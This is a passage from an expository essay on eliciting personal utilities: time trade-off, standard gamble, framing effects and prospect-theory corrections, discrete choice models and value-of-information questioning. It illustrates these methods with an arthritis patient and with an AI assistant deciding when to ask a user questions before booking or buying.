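An assistant works on a screen, but it can explain the question and answer queries as an interviewer does. It can also use the checks that researchers apply to their interviewers. *Estimating an EQ-5D-3L Value Set for Romania Using Time Trade-Off* flagged interviews in which the explanation was too short or the respondent rushed through the tasks. An assistant could discard an answer that took four seconds and ask again another day. It would also have the faults of interviewers. Attema and colleagues point out that respondents find it easier to agree than to disagree, and that even small words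 of encouragement change their reactions. A chatbot that replied "Good choice!" to each answer would influence respondents in the same way.

### People who won't trade

Attema and colleagues cite a review in which an average of 57% of people in time trade-off studies refused to give up any time. The formula gives all of them a utility of 1, as the standard gamble does for a patient who refuses any risk of death.

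Some of these people would trade if the unit were smaller. Someone with mild arthritis might refuse to give up a whole year out of ten but agree to give up one month, which gives a utility of 0.99. Others won't shorten their lives at all, and some object to the question itself. Bursztajn and Hamm describe a patient with a rule against suicide, who may be unable to consider a gamble with a 50% chance of immediate death. The method then makes the patient look more afraid of risk than another method might.

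Researchers disagree about whether to exclude such people from their averages. Attema and colleagues have doubts about excluding them, partly because people with less education refuse more often, so excluding them would distort the sample. An assistant can't exclude its only user, so it should record what happened, such as "refused to give up one month in ten years", rather than a utility of 1. If the refusal is a matter of principle, the assistant can measure the arthritis with a question that doesn't involve dying.

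*What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place on Tissue- and Implant-based Breast Reconstruction?* used such questions. The interviewer offered patients a choice between a certain good reconstruction and a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent one and a 5% chance of a poor one. If the patient took the gamble, the next offer was 90% and 10%. The result is a utility on a local scale from poor to excellent, and the gamble involves no risk of death.

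### Gambles on a whole life

The best evidence that the standard gamble works outside health comes from Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*. In April 2025 they gave 300 British adults an online survey about five invented lives, which differed in work, relationships and physical fitness. In the best life, the person loves their job, sees a lot of their family and plays sport almost every day, while in the worst they are too ill to work and always lonely. The median ratings of the five lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 on the usual 0 to 10 scale of life satisfaction.

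Participants then chose between one of these lives for certain and a gamble on the next better or next worse one. The gamble started with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse life. Each time a participant refused, the risk fell, to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and eventually 1 in a million. Pictures and everyday comparisons helped explain the odds, and participants could answer "can't choose". In the lowest gamble the worse outcome was death, so the researchers could chain all the answers into one scale from death to the best life.

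In the gambles that didn't involve death, 79% of people were averse to risk on average. The median person gave a step down about 2.2 times the weight of an equal step up. That number sounds more exact than it is. If q is the risk of the worse life at which someone is indifferent, then

weight of loss relative to gain = (1 − q) / q

A person who refuses the gamble at a risk of 1 in 2 but accepts it at 1 in 5 has an indifference point between those odds, so the true ratio could be anything from 1 to 4. Cooper and colleagues used the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, a risk of about 0.32, which gives a ratio of 2.2. This method is good enough to show that most people are cautious, but it is a rough basis for deciding how cautious to be on behalf of a particular person.

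Cooper and colleagues also estimated a separate utility curve for each participant from eight personal gambles, but only 53% of these curves reached the usual threshold for a good fit. About 17% of people failed to complete all the gambles, some of which concerned policies for a whole society, and one reason they gave was discomfort with questions about death. Without the gambles on death, the share fell to 10%. This suggests that everyday anchors make the method easier to use, as well as more relevant. But the survey presented the personal gambles as medical decisions, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond differently in other settings.

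### Asking an assistant's user

Suppose an assistant can book a user's flight immediately or first spend ten minutes asking about times, seats and luggage. The best outcome is the right flight with no questions. The worst is a wrong flight that costs £300 to fix. The sure outcome is the right flight after ten minutes of questions.

In a standard gamble, the user states how likely the right flight would have to be before they would let the assistant book without asking. If the user says 99%, the sure outcome has a utility of 0.99 on this local scale. The assistant can also apply the answer directly as a rule, asking first unless the chance of booking the right flight is above 99%.

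In a trade in money, the user states how much they would pay to skip the questions. If they would pay £6 to avoid ten minutes of questions, that is 0.02 of the £300 difference between the best and worst outcomes, so the sure outcome has a utility of 0.98. An assistant with a 98.5% chance of booking the right flight should then book at once, although it should ask first according to the gamble. The arthritis patient had the same problem with higher stakes. The calculation also assumes that every pound matters equally, just as the time trade-off assumes that every year does. For a user with £310 in the bank, losing £300 is much more than 50 times as bad as losing £6.

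Trading hours looks even more like the original method. The user could say how many hours of undisturbed free time are worth as much as ten hours with the assistant interrupting. If the answer is eight, x / t gives 0.80. But in the health version, the years that people give up are replaced by death, which has a utility of 0 by definition. Two hours of lost free time are replaced by something else, perhaps paid work. If each of those hours has a value v, then

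8 + 2 × v = 10 × u, which gives u = 0.8 + 0.2 × v

When v is 0.5, the interrupted hours are worth 0.90 instead of 0.80, so the question has to specify what fills the hours the user gives up.

Another difference is that the arthritis patient can take a fatal gamble only once, while an assistant may book 100 flights. At 98.5% accuracy, about one and a half of them would be wrong, costing £450, and the user would save almost 17 hours of answering questions. Someone who turns down the gamble on a single flight might happily accept it for all 100. Cooper and colleagues note that their study left out repeated gambles. An assistant could ask about a year of bookings instead of a single one, and give the expected number of wrong flights, which is easier to picture than 98.5%.

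The odds are also less certain. The 85% for the arthritis treatment comes from medical data, but the assistant has to estimate its own chance of booking the right flight. If it puts that chance at 99.5% and is right only 95% of the time, it will book five wrong flights in every 100, even if the person's utility was measured perfectly.

Who makes the mistake can also matter. A user may accept a £300 mistake of their own but stop using an assistant that makes the same one, so the description of the worst outcome should include who made the mistake.

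## Framing effects and how far they can be corrected

The arthritis patient gave life with severe arthritis a utility of 0.90 in the standard gamble and 0.80 in the time trade-off. The treatment's utility, 0.85, lies between the two. The patient's condition was the same both times, so unless the gap is noise, it comes from the questions. Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in the answer caused by how a question is asked and not by what is at stake. Economists have formulas that remove some of these effects from utilities. The formulas can reverse the advice the patient gets, so it matters whether they are right for this patient.

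### Survival rates and death rates

The best-known demonstration in medicine is by McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. A teaching page, Carleton College's *Options for treating a cancer*, gives the results of each treatment for 100 people:

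| | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Some participants read how many people were alive at each point. Others read how many had died, which for surgery was 10, 32 and 66. Surgery was more popular with those who read about survival. *Puzzle*, a short account on Statistics.com, reports that 84% of physicians preferred surgery when given survival rates and 50% when given death rates.

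A person may reasonably choose either treatment, depending on whether they care more about the next few months or the chance of living five years. But 90 survivors and 10 deaths describe the same result. The gap of 34 percentage points means that the wording determined the choice for at least a third of the physicians. We can't tell which ones, because each physician saw only one version.

Later experiments had similar results. A review of 40 of them, *Describing treatment effects to patients. How they are expressed makes a difference*, found that people were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read about survival. Treatments in general also looked better when researchers described the benefit as a relative reduction in risk. For example, cutting a risk from 2% to 1% sounds more impressive when described as halving the risk than as reducing it by one percentage point.

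Incomplete descriptions might explain some of this, since someone who reads that 90 people live may not think about the other 10. But in 2026 DeKay found that framing effects persisted even when participants read both the good and the bad results of each option, according to FORRT's *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions in Gains and Losses*, an entry in a database of replications. Of the experiment's 1,697 participants, 477 chose between these fully described options. The experiment's choices were between safer and riskier options in general, not cancer treatments. An assistant should still tell the arthritis patient about both the 85% chance of relief and the 15% risk of death, but it can't assume that this makes the question neutral.

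### Why the standard gamble gives higher values

Economists used to explain the gap between the standard gamble and the time trade-off by saying that most people value distant years less, which makes time trade-off utilities too low. Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities...*, pointed out that if this were the only cause, the standard gamble, which makes no assumption about distant years, could never fit people's preferences worse than the time trade-off does. Yet several studies had found that it did.

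Bleichrodt added three more causes, two of which come from prospect theory. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed this theory to describe how people actually choose under risk. In it, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their current situation or whatever the question presents as certain.

The first cause is loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than equal gains. If the arthritis patient takes life with arthritis as the reference point, a cure is a gain and death is a loss. A loss-averse patient wants better odds before accepting the gamble, which raises the measured utility of arthritis. In the time trade-off, the patient gives up years to gain health, so reluctance to lose years also makes arthritis look better than it is.

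Probability weighting affects only the standard gamble. People tend to treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. If a 90% chance of a cure feels more like 70%, the patient will want a higher chance before accepting the gamble. People switch from overweighting to underweighting at a probability of about 0.35. Most utilities are well above that, so weighting usually raises them, but it could make the utility of a very bad state too low.

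Bleichrodt's remaining cause is scale compatibility, the tendency to pay more attention to whatever is measured in the same units as the answer. The answer to a time trade-off is a number of years, so people focus on years and give up fewer of them. The answer to a standard gamble is a probability, but the question contains three probabilities: the certainty of arthritis, the risk of death and the chance of a cure. Focusing on either of the first two raises the utility, while focusing on the chance of a cure lowers it.

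| Cause | Effect on standard gamble | Effect on time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Less value placed on distant years | None | Lowers utility |
| Loss aversion | Raises utility | Raises utility |
| Probability weighting | Usually raises utility | None |
| Scale compatibility | Unclear | Raises utility |

Some errors in the time trade-off raise its estimates and others lower them, and Bleichrodt suggested that they might roughly cancel. In that case, correcting only for the value of distant years would make the estimates less accurate, because it would remove the one error that offsets the others. Bleichrodt also warned that these are average tendencies and that a particular person's errors may go the other way.

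### Correcting the arthritis patient's answers

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed a correction for the standard gamble. Call the utility of arthritis U. Compared with staying as they are, the patient gains 1 − U from a cure and loses U by dying. At the indifference point, the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

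w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U

which gives

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

Here p is the chance of a cure, w⁺(p) is the weight the patient gives to this chance, w⁻(1 − p) is the weight they give to the risk of death, and λ is the strength of their loss aversion. If λ is 1 and each weight equals the probability itself, U equals p, as in the ordinary standard gamble.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these quantities in 1992. They put λ at 2.25 and described the weights with the formula

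w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 90% chance of a cure then has a weight of 0.71, and a 10% risk of death has a weight of 0.17. The patient's utility becomes

0.71 / (0.71 + 2.25 × 0.17) = 0.65

Correcting for how the patient values distant years moves the time trade-off in the opposite direction. If the value of T years is T to the power 0.7, eight years are worth 0.8^0.7, or 0.86, of ten years, so the utility rises from 0.80 to 0.86. Loss aversion requires a second correction. If s is the share of the value of the ten years that the patient keeps, then

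U = s / (s + λ × (1 − s))

If λ is 2.25 and all years are equally valuable, the utility of arthritis falls to 0.64. The patient should have the treatment only if that utility is below 0.85, and the table shows what each correction would mean for this decision.

| Method | Correction | Utility of arthritis | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | None | 0.90 | Stay as you are |
| Standard gamble | Loss aversion | 0.80 | Have the treatment |
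| Standard gamble | Probability weighting | 0.81 | Have the treatment |
| Standard gamble | Both | 0.65 | Have the treatment |
| Time trade-off | None | 0.80 | Have the treatment |
| Time trade-off | Distant years | 0.86 | Stay as you are |
| Time trade-off | Loss aversion | 0.64 | Have the treatment |
| Time trade-off | Both | 0.72 | Have the treatment |

If the assistant corrects the gamble fully and the time trade-off only for distant years, the gamble switches to favoring treatment and the time trade-off switches to favoring no treatment.

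The numbers behind these corrections are also less reliable than two decimal places suggest. As Oliver (2003) explains in *The internal consistency of the standard gamble*, Tversky and Kahneman derived the probability weights from 25 people who chose between gambles for money. Oliver tested the formula on 30 people, mostly students, who chose between a certain number of healthy years and gambles on living longer or dying sooner. He valued the same number of years through different gambles, which should all give the same result. Without any correction, three of seven comparisons showed a significant difference, and the number was the same with the full correction. Correcting only for probability weighting raised it to five, while correcting only for loss aversion lowered it to one. A sample of 30 is too small to settle the question, but this is some reason to prefer 0.80 to 0.65 for the arthritis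 patient.

Using average figures for how much people discount distant years is also risky. *Time preference bias in Time Trade Off* reports an average correction of only about 0.03, and advises against applying a standard discount rate instead of each person's own. Adding 0.03 would raise the arthritis patient's time trade-off value to 0.83, which still favors treatment.

### Measuring each person's biases

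The alternative is to measure this patient's own loss aversion, λ. If probability weighting is ignored, the standard gamble favors treatment when λ is above about 1.6 and no treatment when it is below that. The assistant can't tell from an average λ of 2.25 which side of that threshold the patient is on.

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, took these measurements from 99 students in Rotterdam, in computer sessions of about 55 minutes. The students imagined falling ill at 50 and living until 70, and valued three health states with both methods. They also chose between medicines with uncertain effects on length of life. The researchers used these choices to estimate each student's loss aversion, probability weights and value of extra or lost years, without assuming a standard formula for any of the three. Two students refused to give up any years, which left 97.

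These are the average utilities before and after correction:

| Health state | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Corrected time trade-off | Corrected standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight problems with walking and usual activities | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Moderate problems with walking, slight problems with usual activities, slight pain | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Moderate problems with walking and usual activities, slight problems with self-care, severe pain | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

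Before the correction, the methods differed significantly for all three states. With the flexible measurements, the correction left no significant differences. When the researchers instead fitted standard curves to each student's answers, gaps of about 0.1 remained.

The students also differed widely. The median λ was 2, but for the middle half of the group it ranged from 1.00 to 3.52, and over a quarter of the students weren't loss-averse. For gains, 58% showed the usual pattern of probability weighting and 42% showed the opposite. Correcting with average figures would therefore push many people's utilities in the wrong direction.

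Even the correction for distant years unexpectedly lowered the time trade-off value instead of raising it, because most students felt the first lost years more strongly than later ones. Someone who thinks of ten years as theirs and counts back from the end may feel that losing two takes away more than a fifth of the total value, while someone who counts forward from today may feel that it takes away less. The correction can therefore go up or down depending on where the person starts counting.

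Measuring values individually doesn't guarantee accuracy, either. In the study by Lipman and colleagues, 29 students gave a health state a lower value than another state that was worse in at least one respect and better in none. Leaving them out didn't change the main results for the group. But an assistant whose only user was one of those 29 would be correcting an answer that contradicts another.

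### Whether agreement shows that a correction is right

When two methods agree after correction, they may be closer to the truth or share a new error. The corrected values in Rotterdam are surprisingly low. Having slight problems with walking and usual activities was valued at 0.49, so ten years in that state would be worth less than five in full health. In the Dutch value set, the same state has a value of 0.876. Part of the difference existed before the correction, perhaps because the participants were young and healthy, but the correction made it much larger.

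In a second paper, *The Corrective Approach*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) raise the possibility that corrections squeeze all utilities towards the middle of the scale, which would mechanically bring two methods into closer agreement. The averages in the table suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The distance between the mildest and the most severe state shrank by about a fifth with each method, while the gap between methods shrank by at least two-thirds. If the correction had only squeezed the utilities together, both would have shrunk by the same proportion. But an average gap near zero can hide large gaps in opposite directions for individual students.

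Another study, by van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, shows why agreement is a poor guide to the best correction. They asked 45 healthy people to value six states of rheumatoid arthritis, and analyzed the answers of 43. For the standard gamble they used Tversky and Kahneman's averages, but tried three assumptions about the reference point. For the arthritis patient's answer of 0.90, those assumptions give:

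| How the patient sees the gamble | Corrected utility |
|---|---|
| Both outcomes are losses compared with full health | 0.83 |
| Both outcomes are gains compared with death | 0.71 |
| A cure is a gain and death is a loss, compared with arthritis | 0.65 |

The version in which both outcomes are gains agreed best with the time trade-off. But van Osch and colleagues found it implausible that people take immediate death as their starting point, especially when the instructions ask them to imagine already having arthritis. They preferred the third version, which gave lower values than the time trade-off. They concluded that the time trade-off gives values that are too high, and that its errors don't cancel out, contrary to what Bleichrodt had suggested.

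When gambling with years of life, about 65% of people were cautious, 25% sought risk and 10% were neutral. Because of this variation, the correction for distant years made little difference on average, though it can still matter for an individual.

These choices also have large effects on policy. *The Corrective Approach* gives the example of a treatment that costs €20,000 a year and restores full health to people with the second health state in the Rotterdam study. Its cost per QALY is about €51,000 with the time trade-off and €68,000 with the standard gamble, but about €36,000 and €37,000 after correction. The correction makes the treatment look more cost-effective because it lowers the value of being ill while full health stays at 1. An assistant that applied the same correction would favour risky cures more for the same reason. When the paper appeared, no country had adopted such corrections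 in its guidelines.

### Whether loss aversion is a mistake

The corrections treat loss aversion as an error. Bleichrodt argues that expected utility is still the best theory of how people should choose, even though they often don't follow it. An adviser who applies it to distorted answers will give distorted advice, so the adviser needs to correct the answers first.

But losses may hurt more than equal gains please, in which case someone who gives them more weight is reporting how losses really affect them. Lipman and colleagues accept that loss aversion can reflect a real preference, but propose keeping it separate from the utility, which would describe only how good or bad a health state is. Policymakers could then decide whether to give extra weight to preventing losses.

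In the arthritis patient's case, the disagreement changes the advice. Suppose the utility of arthritis is 0.80 after correcting for loss aversion alone, so a cure is a gain of 0.20 and death is a loss of 0.80. The treatment has an 85% chance of a cure and a 15% chance of death, so the expected gain is 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17 and the expected loss is 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12. The gain is larger, so the patient should accept. If the loss counts 2.25 times, the expected loss rises to 0.27, and the patient should refuse. Both calculations use the same utility, so the advice depends entirely on whether the patient's extra dislike of losses should count.

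The patient has already refused a pill with a 20% risk of death. The fully corrected utility of 0.65 implies that they should accept one with a 34% risk. Averages from gambles for money aren't enough to justify telling someone that they were that wrong about their own life. But the correction does give the assistant a good reason to ask whether the patient would still refuse if they thought of the treatment's result, rather than their present life, as the starting point. If the patient changes their mind and is happy with the change, the first answer was probably a framing effect. If they understand both descriptions and still dread the loss, the assistant should respect that.

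The patient may want extra caution when a decision involves a risk of death but not when choosing between two painkillers with mild side effects. Keeping the utility and the loss aversion as separate numbers would also let the assistant use the same utility for arthritis in both decisions and give losses extra weight only in the first.

Loss aversion is harder to defend in small decisions that repeat. The user who wanted a 99% chance of the right flight before letting the assistant book without asking would need only 97.8% after a correction for loss aversion, close to the 98% implied by the same user's answer in money. But the full formula, which also corrects for probability weighting, lowers the threshold to 91%. An assistant that booked at that level could get nine flights in a hundred wrong, at a cost of £2,700, while the user values skipping the hundred questions at only £600. The standard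 probability weights change fastest close to certainty, so they are least safe to use when a user demands a very reliable assistant.

### Questions that need less correction

An assistant can also check for framing effects by asking a question in reverse. In the time trade-off, the patient said that eight years in full health were worth ten with arthritis. The assistant could later ask how many years with arthritis would be worth eight in full health. A consistent patient would say ten, but a loss-averse one would ask for more, because arthritis is now the loss and the extra years are the gain.

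Bleichrodt, Pinto and Abellan-Perpiñan (2003), in *A Consistency Test of the Time Trade-Off*, did this with economics students in Barcelona, who valued back pain in two interviews two weeks apart. Of 51 students, 42 gave usable answers. When the original question was about 13, 19 or 24 years of back pain, the reversed question produced significantly lower utilities. The difference was not significant at 31 and 38 years. This is a problem for the usual question, which covers ten years, a shorter period than any in the test, although the paper mentions two other studies that found less evidence of inconsistency.

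If the arthritis patient answers 12 years to the reversed question, the utility is 8 / 12, or 0.67. The assistant then has a range from 0.67 to 0.80 without needing to know the patient's λ. Both ends are below 0.85, so the time trade-off favors treatment whichever way the assistant asks. The reversed question doesn't expose every error, because the answer is still in years and scale compatibility can affect both versions in the same direction.

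For outcomes that come in amounts, such as money or time, a different kind of question avoids probability weighting altogether. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, call it the trade-off method. Suppose a freelancer compares two contracts whose pay depends on whether a project succeeds:

| | Contract A | Contract B |
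|---|---|---|
| Project fails | £200 | £100 |
| Project succeeds, first question | £1,000 | £1,150 makes them equal |
| Project succeeds, second question | £1,150 | £1,350 makes them equal |

In both questions, the extra pay for success in Contract B makes up for the same £100 loss if the project fails. Going from £1,000 to £1,150 must therefore be worth as much to the freelancer as going from £1,150 to £1,350. In symbols, with w as the weight the freelancer gives to success and u as the utility of money,

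w × [u(1,150) − u(1,000)] = (1 − w) × [u(200) − u(100)] = w × [u(1,350) − u(1,150)]

The weight w is the same at both ends, so it cancels. Neither the freelancer nor the assistant needs to know how likely the project is to succeed, as long as the freelancer thinks it equally likely in both questions. This would suit an assistant that can't reliably state its own chance of success.

The method takes more questions than a standard gamble, and each answer becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake can carry over. It also can't value arthritis directly, because it needs outcomes measured in amounts, such as pounds or years. When Wakker and Deneffe tried it with both money and length of life, the utility curves had a similar shape, but people were more cautious in gambles over length of life. Wakker and Deneffe attributed the extra caution to stronger departures from expected utility.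 This is another reason not to correct answers about health using a correction estimated from gambles for money.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommended corrected utilities for cases in which an adviser can't resolve inconsistencies by talking to the person. An assistant usually can. When it shows the arthritis patient the two answers, it can add that fear of loss may have raised both. A correction formula is more useful when the patient is unavailable or too ill to answer. Even then, the assistant should show how the advice changes with λ.

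### Ratings and comparisons in AI training

Developers also have to choose a format when they collect feedback on an assistant's answers. They can ask people to rate each answer from one to five or to pick the better of two. They can ask which answer is more helpful or which has the worse mistake. The experiments on health and money above did not measure how much the format changes feedback to an AI system, but they give reasons to expect a difference. If people give more weight to losses, a question about mistakes may favor a cautious answer that a question about helpfulness would not. Similarly, asking for a length score next to the overall rating might draw attention to length.

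A developer can test for framing effects by showing the same person the same pair of answers in more than one format, in a random order. If each group saw only one format, a difference between groups would show that the format matters, as it did for the physicians McNeil and colleagues studied, but not whose feedback it changed. If a user rates a short answer four out of five and a long one three, then picks the long one when the two appear side by side, the assistant should keep the ratings and the choice with the wording of each question, and ask the user what made the difference, rather than average the results into a mild preference.

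## Discrete choice questions and choosing the next question

Asking a user to pick the better of two answers is the simplest kind of discrete choice question. A discrete choice experiment is a planned series of such questions. Respondents don't have to identify the point at which two options become equally good, which most people find difficult even with an interviewer's help. But each choice shows only which option the respondent prefers, not by how much, so the method needs many choices, and a single user may make only a dozen.

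### From choices to weights

*From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), which presents an AI-assisted tool for building such surveys, describes the usual steps. The researchers choose attributes and levels, combine the levels into options and show respondents two or more options at a time. For the assistant that shops on a user's behalf, the attributes could be questions per week (1, 5 or 20) and unwanted spending per month (£0, £20 or £50). One pair might be:

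| | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per week | 5 | 1 |
| Unwanted spending per month | £20 | £50 |

These levels combine into 9 arrangements and 36 pairs, but only 9 of the pairs involve a trade-off. In the other 27, one arrangement is at least as good on both attributes, so the choice is obvious and the assistant learns little from the answer. Six attributes with four levels each would give over eight million pairs, so researchers have to select a small set that varies the attributes independently.

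Each option has a value V, the sum of the values of its levels. The logit model turns the difference between two options' values into the probability that a person chooses one over the other. AI training uses the same formula to link scores to choices.

Suppose each weekly question lowers V by 0.1 for this user, and each pound of unwanted spending lowers it by 0.04. V is then −1.3 for arrangement A and −2.1 for B. The difference is 0.8, and 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that the user will choose A 69% of the time. A computer finds the weights by trying different numbers and keeping those that make the user's actual choices most probable.

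The ratio of the weights gives an exchange rate. Here it is 0.1 / 0.04 = 2.5, so the person would accept £2.50 more unwanted spending a month to be asked one question fewer per week. An assistant needs this kind of number to decide whether to interrupt.

### Strong preferences and consistent answers

A second user might have the same exchange rate but answer less carefully and choose A only 60% of the time. The model would fit this with weights of 0.05 and 0.02, half the first user's. But someone who answers carefully and cares half as much about both attributes would make the same choices. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the choices alone, because the size of the weights reflects both how much the user cares and how consistently they answer.

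The exchange rate is still £2.50 for both users, so an assistant can safely compare ratios of weights. It shouldn't conclude from the smaller weights that the second user cares less about money. If a user gets tired halfway through a survey, the later answers will also produce smaller weights, although their values haven't changed.

Perfect consistency causes a different problem. If some set of weights correctly predicts all twelve of a user's choices, each doubling of those weights makes the choices more probable, so the best-fitting weights are infinite. Even the exchange rate may be known only within a range, since any rate between £1 and £6 might fit all twelve choices.

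### Putting the results on the utility scale

For health, the weights also have to fit the usual scale from being dead to full health. One way is to make length of life an attribute. Suppose the arthritis patient chooses between ten years with severe arthritis and seven years in full health, both followed by death. If each year in full health adds a to the value of a life, and arthritis takes away b per year, then

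V = years × (a − b), and utility of arthritis = (a − b) / a

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the utility is 0.80. The life with arthritis has a value of 4.0 and the healthy life 3.5, so we expect the patient to choose the longer life 62% of the time. A less consistent patient might have a = 0.25 and b = 0.05, but the utility would still be 0.80 because lower consistency reduces a and b by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged.

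Like the time trade-off, this version assumes that every year counts the same. It also works badly for someone who pays little attention to length of life, because their a is close to zero and dividing by a small, uncertain number can produce almost any utility.

The other way is to include being dead as an option in some of the choices, and estimate its value along with the rest. If full health has a value of 0, severe arthritis −0.6 and being dead −3, the utility of arthritis is

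(−0.6 − (−3)) / (0 − (−3)) = 0.80

If a patient never chooses death, the model has no lower limit for the value of death. As that value falls towards minus infinity, the utility of every health state rises towards 1, as it does for people who refuse to give up any time in a time trade-off. In a large survey, enough people choose death to prevent this, but the assistant has only one respondent. Local anchors avoid the problem for everyday decisions.

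### Borrowing from other people

*Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences* (Toubia, Johnson and colleagues) uses hierarchical Bayes, a common solution to the shortage of answers. The model assumes that each person's weights come from a population with some average and some spread. A computer estimates each person's weights from their choices and the current estimate of the population, then uses everyone's weights to improve the population estimate, and repeats this many times. As in the earlier example of six people, the less reliable a person's answers are, the further their estimate moves towards the average.

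Suppose other users would accept an average of £2.50 a month in unwanted spending to avoid one question a week, with a standard deviation of £1. Based on a new user's twelve choices alone, the estimate for that user is £8, with a typical error of £2. The reliability of this estimate is 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2, so the adjusted estimate moves only a fifth of the way from the average to £8, which gives £3.60. If the user's true value is £8, the assistant will keep asking a weekly question that saves £4 a month, although the user would accept losing £8 to avoid it. With 48 choices, the error would fall to about £1 and the adjusted estimate would rise to £5.25, still well below £8.

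For most users, this borrowing makes the estimate more accurate, because a figure as extreme as £8 is more often noise than a true preference. For the few people who really are unusual, it can make the estimate less accurate. The assumed shape of the population also matters. Under a normal distribution, a true value of £8 would be practically impossible. A mixture of several groups, which Toubia and colleagues mention as an alternative, could include a small group of users who can't stand interruptions, and a user's estimate would move towards that group if their answers were consistent with belonging to it.

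There is little direct evidence on what borrowing does to unusual users. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its system learns how answers to survey questions go together across a population, and adjusts a language model to predict one person's remaining answers. In a survey of 858 Americans' opinions and beliefs, personalizing the predictions improved accuracy overall but lowered it by 3.7 percentage points on questions where the person agreed with the majority. The improvement therefore came from questions where the person held a minority view.

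This is encouraging for people with a few unpopular opinions. But the system may still work poorly for someone whose opinions combine in a rare way, such as a deeply religious person with very liberal views on immigration, because it relies on the usual combinations. Xu and colleagues suggest asking more questions of users whose answers don't fit the population's pattern well, but they haven't tested this.

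### Asking only what could change the decision

Knowledge about other people can also help to choose the questions. Chajewska and colleagues start with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the new user's utilities, estimated from people who have already been interviewed. Their program then repeats four steps:

1. Find the best decision, given what is known about the user so far.
2. Estimate how much utility the user would lose on average if this decision turned out to be wrong for them.
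3. If the expected loss is below a set threshold, stop and recommend the decision.
4. Otherwise ask the standard-gamble question with the highest value of information, update the distribution and start again.

The value of information is the expected utility of deciding after the answer, minus the expected utility of deciding now. Suppose the assistant knows only that the arthritis patient's utility is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.6 and 1. The average is 0.80, so without any questions it would recommend the treatment, which has a utility of 0.85. It could ask one standard-gamble question about the pill:

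| Chance of a cure in the question | Expected utility after the answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.850 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.875 | 0.025 |
| 85% | 0.878 | 0.028 |
| 95% | 0.866 | 0.016 |

Asking the question at 70% would not help, because the assistant would recommend the treatment whichever answer the patient gave. At 85%, there is a 37.5% chance that the patient refuses the pill. If they do, their average utility would be 0.925, and the assistant would recommend refusing the treatment.

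Chajewska and colleagues prove that, for any one outcome, the best question is always at a point where two decisions are equally good. In this example that question repeats the treatment decision, so the method saves no effort. The method is more useful when a decision depends on dozens of utilities, since most of them may not matter for a given person. The program can ask one question about a miscarriage and the next about something else, whereas an ordinary standard gamble stays with one outcome until it reaches the indifference point.

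They applied the method to prenatal testing. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for conditions such as Down's syndrome, or no test. Both tests increase the risk of miscarriage, and the one that is more accurate and available earlier increases it more. Doctors commonly recommended testing to every woman over 35, although the best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

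The model had 108 outcomes, and the data consisted of utilities from 51 pregnant women in an earlier study. Chajewska and colleagues estimated the prior from four-fifths of the women and tested the program on the rest, rotating the groups. The ranges below cover mothers of different ages:

| Stopping threshold | Average number of questions | Most questions | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
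| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 16 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9–9.0 | 16 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

These are very few questions for 108 outcomes. They should also be fairly easy to answer, because they were usually far from the woman's indifference point. The average distance was 0.41 for the first question and 0.21 for the second.

But the test took each reply from the women's utilities on file instead of asking them, so the replies contained no mistakes. Real users make mistakes, and this program treats every answer as certain. If the arthritis patient misreads a question and accepts a pill they would really refuse, the program rules out their true utility and never returns to it. A model that allows for response errors, like the logit model, would lower the probability of that utility without ruling it out.

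For an individual, the largest loss also matters more than the average. A loss of 0.28 on a scale from the worst outcome to the best is a serious mistake, and the program can make it because it stops asking questions when the expected loss is small. In the arthritis example, the expected loss is 0.028 before any questions. With a threshold of 0.03, the assistant would recommend the treatment without asking anything, and a patient with a utility of 0.98 would lose 0.13.

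The prior can also keep the assistant from discovering that a user is unusual. If nearly all earlier users refused to let an assistant borrow money for them, a question about borrowing has almost no expected value, so the assistant never asks the one user who would welcome such borrowing. Asking a few questions at random, or letting users correct the stored values, would reduce this risk.

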